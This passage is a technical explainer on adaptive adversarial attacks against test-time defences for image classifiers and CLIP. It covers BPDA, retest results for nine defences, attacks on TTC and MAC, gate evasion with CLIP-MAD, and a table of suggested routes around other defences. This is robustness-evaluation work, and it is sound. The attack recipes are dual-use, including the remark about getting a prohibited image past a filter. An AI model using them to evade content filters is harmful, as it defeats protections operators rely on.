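Attacks that take the defence into account became the expected test through research on conventional classifiers. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner warned that obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking, give defences a false sense of security. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues tuned attacks to individual defences. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) reports that both teams easily broke a number of published defences. Defences that optimise at test time had mostly not been tested this way. RobustBench, a public leaderboard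 of robust classifiers, excludes them because its standard attacks may not work properly on them.

### Approximating the backward pass

To run PGD on the whole system, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the incoming image. If $u = D(x)$ is the repaired image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(D(x), y) = J_D(x)^\top\, \nabla_u L(u, y).$$

An ordinary backward pass through CLIP computes the last factor. $J_D$ is the matrix of derivatives of every repaired pixel value with respect to every input pixel value. It may be zero or undefined, or take too much computation to obtain.

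Athalye and colleagues worked around this with BPDA, the shortcut that other researchers later used against DiffPure and CLIPure-Diff. In the backward pass, BPDA can use the derivatives of any smooth function that behaves like the defence, usually the identity, which replaces $J_D$ with $I$. Each attack step then repairs the current image, computes CLIP's gradient at the repaired image and applies it to the unrepaired one.

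Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of eight levels, about 36 apart. Values of 126 and 127 both become 109, so the derivative is zero and gives PGD no direction. BPDA instead uses the gradient at the rounded image, which may indicate that a higher value would raise the loss. The attacker then raises 126 to 130, which rounds to 146, so a change of 4 in the input value changes the rounded value by about 36.

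The identity is a poor substitute for the repair if the repair responds strongly to its input. In the earlier one-dimensional purifier, the true derivative was −2, but the identity's derivative is +1, so the attack would move in the wrong direction. Croce and colleagues warn that this version of BPDA can be weak against defences with many iterations. A failed BPDA attack is therefore only modest evidence of robustness.

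### Nine test-time defences retested

The same team retested nine defences for conventional classifiers. The attacker had all the weights and knew the whole procedure, but didn't know the random draws in advance. The table gives accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. The last column compares running time with that of the base model, which is the same classifier without the test-time defence.

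| Defence | Reported | Retested | Base model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Closed-loop control of activations | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Online self-supervised purification | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Purification with one learned gradient step | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
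| AID-Purifier, guided by an attack detector | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adaptive denoising purification (ADP) | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine retests. The designers of closed-loop control had claimed 50%, so its accuracy fell further than the comparison with 34.5% suggests. The 34.5% comes from the retesting team's reproduction of the original test.

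On the five base models that were already robust, the defences lowered accuracy under these attacks by 0 to 5.5 points. Many of the tests used only 1,000 images, so a loss of one or two points is weak evidence of harm, and the safer conclusion is that the defences added nothing to these models. On the other four, which had little or no robustness, like plain CLIP, the defences raised accuracy by 3.7 to 33.7 points. The largest gain was ADP's, from zero to 33.7%, which is still less than half the accuracy originally reported for it.

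No single attack was best for all nine defences. For Hedge Defense, which CLIP researchers use as a baseline, the team combined two attacks. Adversarial images computed on the base model left that model with 63.0% accuracy and the defended system with 65.9%. The team then attacked a shortened defence with 5 steps instead of 20. They used BPDA, averaged each gradient over four random starts, and ran APGD for 50 iterations against each of five wrong classes. The resulting images reduced the full 20-step defence to 61.1% accuracy. The 61.0% in the table counts only images that the defended system classified correctly under both attacks.

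Closed-loop control optimises a set of offsets for each image and adds them to the network's intermediate activations. Its designers had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because gradients through the optimisation were too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues held the optimised offsets fixed and computed gradients through the last forward pass. Repeating the designers' 20-step PGD with this gradient reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%.

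Online purification repairs an image by making the classifier's outputs for two altered copies agree, and it tries eleven repair budgets with five steps each. The team used a different approximation for this defence, averaging the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images instead of using only the final one, so that every stage of the repair moved towards misclassification. For ADP, they differentiated the whole procedure without approximation and averaged each gradient over 200 random draws.

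Anti-adversary failed even against RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries, RayS reduced the defended model's accuracy to 66.6%, the same as the base model's under that attack. Making a classifier more confident in its own prediction flattens the loss around the image, which hinders attacks that rely on gradients or scores, but it doesn't move the boundary between classes. Even 66.6% is too high an estimate of robustness, since APGD images computed on the base model reduced the accuracy of both systems to 63.7%.

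The study also found that transferring AutoAttack images can overstate a defence's accuracy. By default, the software returns the original image if the attack fails or the model already misclassifies it, so for a robust base model, most of the "attacked" images are unaltered. SODEF kept 60.9% accuracy against transferred AutoAttack images but only 52.2% against APGD images that maximised the loss on every input. The problem hardly matters for plain CLIP, which AutoAttack almost always fools, but it could seriously inflate results for a test-time defence on top of a fine-tuned encoder.

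### An attack on TTC that its designers derived

Xing and colleagues set out an adaptive attack on TTC in their appendix. Let $\varphi(z) = z + \delta^*(z)$ be the image after the counterattack, where $\delta^*(z)$ is the perturbation that moves the embedding of $z$ furthest within TTC's budget. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\varphi(z), y).$$

This is one optimisation inside another, because every change to $z$ changes the counterattack that TTC will compute. The appendix replaces the inner one with a single step from random noise $\delta^0$:

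$$\varphi(z) \approx z + \delta^0 + \eta\, \nabla_\delta \big\| f(z + \delta) - f(z) \big\| \Big|_{\delta = \delta^0}.$$

An attacker would use it as follows:

1. Draw the noise $\delta^0$ and encode both $z$ and $z + \delta^0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the distance between the two embeddings, which predicts TTC's first step.
3. Add the noise and the predicted step to $z$, and compute CLIP's classification loss for the result.
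4. Differentiate that loss with respect to $z$, including the way $z$ affects the predicted step, and take a PGD step.

If $q(z)$ is the gradient from the second step of the list, the derivative of the approximate defence is

$$\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial z} \approx I + \eta\, \frac{\partial q}{\partial z}.$$

The second term contains second derivatives of the encoder. Dropping it turns the attack into BPDA with the identity as the approximation. The test of CLIPure was flawed because it omitted a similar term.

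TTC pushes an image's embedding away from its current position without specifying where it should end up. An attacker can therefore look for an image of a cat that CLIP classifies as a dog, and whose embedding TTC moves even further towards "dog".

The approximation leaves out the gate, the later counterattack steps and the weighted average over steps. The formula also uses the raw gradient, whereas PGD with an l-infinity budget normally uses the gradient's sign. The derivative of the sign is zero almost everywhere, so an attack on that version would need BPDA for the sign operation. Averaging over several draws of $\delta^0$ would account for the random start.

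Xing and colleagues don't report TTC's accuracy under this attack. They did test it against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which lowers the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, and TTC's accuracy was 38.2% at 1/255. But they computed that attack, like their PGD attacks, without the counterattack, so the result is only weak evidence of how accurate TTC would be under an adaptive attack.

The omitted gate is easier to exploit. When an image's drift exceeds the threshold, TTC adds only random noise, which hardly helps. The attacker therefore needs an image that CLIP misclassifies and that drifts slightly more than usual under weak noise. TTC's threshold sweep suggests that this would greatly reduce robust accuracy. Setting the threshold to 0.05, which stops nearly all counterattacks, lowered robust accuracy against ordinary PGD at 1/255 from 39.2% to 4.6%.

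### CLIP-MAD and the assumed difference

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, turns this weakness into a general attack. According to its abstract, six recent state-of-the-art test-time defences for CLIP fail under basic adaptive attacks, so their reported robustness is substantially overstated. All six use a measurement that supposedly differs between clean and attacked images to determine whether to keep plain CLIP's prediction or change it.

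The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), targets that measurement. In the notation used earlier for gates, where a score $s$ of at least $\theta$ triggers the correction, an attack of this general kind can maximise

$$L(z, y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ s(z) - \theta\big).$$

$L$ is plain CLIP's loss, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for images that would trigger the correction. This formula illustrates the principle and may not be the paper's exact objective. If the score is below $\theta$ and CLIP is wrong, the system returns CLIP's wrong answer.

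Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and an attacker has found two altered versions of a cat photograph. On the first, dog leads cat by 0.039 in cosine similarity and the score is 1.25. On the second, dog leads by only 0.015 and the score is 0.30. PGD selects the first because its loss is higher, but its score is above the threshold, so the gate applies the correction, which may restore "cat". The second is below the threshold, so the gate leaves it unchanged, and with $\tau = 100$ CLIP gives dog a probability of about 82%.

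Standard budgets are large enough for such a compromise. In the earlier first-order example, changes of a third of a level were enough to make cat and dog equal. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 has twelve times that amount and can use most of it on the score.

This undermines the reported detection rates of gated defences. The attacked images in those tests came from PGD, which ignored the score, so they sample only what one attack produces rather than everything the budget allows. CLIP-MAD widens that distribution, and its abstract calls this efficient because the attack avoids compute-intensive full gradient calculations. The saving is plausible, because if the gate lets the image through, the correction never runs and the attacker needn't differentiate through it. The method can also be combined with existing attacks to make them stronger.

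Across 13 datasets, the paper reports markedly lower robustness for diverse defences. The abstract doesn't name the six defences or give accuracies, so it doesn't show how much robustness each one loses. It does identify a weakness in a design shared by most recent CLIP defences.

Evasion should be harder when keeping the score low conflicts with causing misclassification. In Backdoor as Probe, the defence of Wang and colleagues, the score depends mainly on activity along one direction in one layer, and the attacker can move the image in many other directions. CSR's gate looks harder to evade. An image passes only if blurring hardly changes its embedding, so the attack must survive the blur, and low-frequency attacks need a much larger budget to do the same damage. Colour attacks survive blurring, but they aren't limited to small changes in each pixel value.

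A defender could remove the gate and correct every image. This would prevent easy attacks on the gate but lose the clean accuracy that the gate protects. An attacker could still differentiate through the correction.

### Kim and Um's attack on their own defence

Kim and Um tested MAC, their multi-view counterattack, with an attack that runs the full defence at every step and maximises the cross-entropy loss of the defended output. The attack takes 100 PGD steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255, with one random start, as in the main PGD test. But the backward pass replaces the defence with the identity function, so the gradients don't pass through the defence itself.

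The table gives the average robust accuracy over ten datasets, in per cent. MTA pools the embeddings of up to 127 views. DI²-FGSM is the attack that randomly resizes the image during its search.

| Defence | PGD on plain CLIP | DI²-FGSM on plain CLIP | PGD on MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 37.5 | 20.8 | 36.2 |
| MTA | 25.8 | 14.5 | 29.8 |
| TTC | 6.8 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| MAC | 45.2 | 21.3 | 17.5 |

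MAC loses more than 60% of its robust accuracy when the attack takes it into account. Kim and Um point out that MAC still does better than TTC in the last column. But the attack was designed for MAC, and the other rows appear to show how the attack's images transfer to defences it didn't target. Those rows don't test R-TPT, MTA or TTC against adaptive attacks, so R-TPT's 36.2% isn't evidence that R-TPT is twice as robust as MAC.

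A better attack would probably reduce MAC's 17.5% further. DI²-FGSM, which ignores MAC, comes within four points of the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack's identity approximation also ignores the rotations, shifts and changes of scale that create MAC's second view. A 4% shift moves a 224-pixel image by about nine pixels, so the gradient for that view would end up at the wrong pixels. Because PGD patterns change from pixel to pixel, a misplaced gradient may be little better than noise. Rotation and shifting are differentiable, so an attacker could send the gradient back to the right pixels and use BPDA only for the counterattack.

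### Routes through other defences

The published procedures of other defences suggest how an attacker could attack them. The table lists the main obstacle for each defence and a practical way round it. These are starting points for attacks, not measured results.

| Defence | Main obstacle | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | Tunes the prompt for each image | Ignore the tuning and attack the vote over random views |
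| ReACT-CLIP | Gate and random noise | Average gradients over noise draws and penalise the score |
| DOC | Random directions in every counterattack step | Unroll a step or two and average over the directions |
| Backdoor as Probe | Gate, then three gradient steps | Keep the probed activity below the threshold |
| TTC with the strong-noise gate | Gate, then five gradient steps | Keep the drift under strong noise below 0.85 |

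R-TPT has no yes-or-no gate, so the simplest evasion doesn't apply. But the weighted vote provided almost all of the robustness in Sheng and colleagues' ablation, so an attack that fools the vote should defeat most of the defence. The attacker would compute CLIP's gradient for a sample of random crops and map each gradient back to the original image. Cropping is differentiable, so the attack doesn't need BPDA.

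ReACT-CLIP, the defence by Malik and colleagues, takes no gradient steps. Apart from the gate, it corrects an image by encoding noisy copies and combining their embeddings, and an attacker can differentiate through both operations with ordinary software. The attacker can handle the noise by averaging gradients over several random draws. Both parts of the gate's score are also differentiable for a fixed draw.

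A designer who runs an adaptive attack should compare its result with that of a transfer attack. Croce and colleagues advise that the adaptive attack should be stronger, and that if it isn't, it is probably flawed. They saw this problem in the original evaluations of AID-Purifier and of reversal with natural supervision, where the designers' adaptive attacks did no better than transferred images. When Croce and colleagues attacked both defences themselves, they measured lower accuracies.

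They also recommend checking results with gradient-free attacks, including one that uses only labels, and fixing random seeds to separate the effect of randomness from that of the optimisation. If an adaptive test used BPDA only with the identity approximation, trying other approximations is an obvious next step.

### Cost, randomness and secrecy

Adaptive attacks take more computation, and some defenders count this as protection. Kim and Um measured MAC at 0.14 seconds per image, so 100 forward runs of the defence take about 14 seconds, plus the time for the backward passes. The attack on Hedge Defense used 1,000 gradient estimates per image (five classes × 50 iterations × four draws), each with about six forward and six backward passes. Hedge Defense takes 9 ms per step on CLIP, so a similar attack would take just under a minute per image on one consumer graphics card.

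The computation needed for such an attack may discourage someone who wants to alter millions of images, but not someone who wants to get one prohibited picture past a filter. The attacker can run the attack once and reuse the image, while the operator has to run the defence on every query. Shortcuts also help the attacker, as with the five-step version of Hedge Defense. The computation is a greater problem for evaluators because they need results for thousands of images, and this is why the full-loop test of TARO used a small sample.

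An attacker can't know which random draw a future query will receive, but can average gradients over many draws to find images that fool the system on most of them. Randomness added about two points to the robust accuracy of reversal with natural supervision, which Croce and colleagues measured at 58.4% with random draws and 56.4% with a fixed seed.

Fresh draws also give the attacker more chances. If an image fools the defence on 30% of draws and the operator allows five attempts, at least one succeeds with probability

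$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

An operator who stores the answer for each image would stop exact repeats, but the attacker could change one pixel value slightly and submit the image again.

Keeping the defence secret can help against some attackers. Images that Kim and Um computed against MAC hardly lowered R-TPT's accuracy, and MTA was slightly more accurate on them than on ordinary PGD images, so an attacker who guesses the wrong defence may gain little. But an attacker may not need to guess, because DI²-FGSM uses no information about any defence and still cut R-TPT's accuracy from 37.5% to 20.8% and MTA's from 25.8% to 14.5%. Both defences rely on moving the attacker's pattern, and moving it does less against a perturbation computed with random resizing.

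An attacker who can query the system can use RayS, which needs only the predicted labels, so hiding the weights, the scores and the defence doesn't block it. Its 10,000 queries would take about four and a half minutes on a system that spends 26 ms on each image, the time CSR takes to correct one. A limit on queries per user would slow this attack considerably, but it wouldn't affect an attacker who computes the image on their own computer and submits only the finished version.
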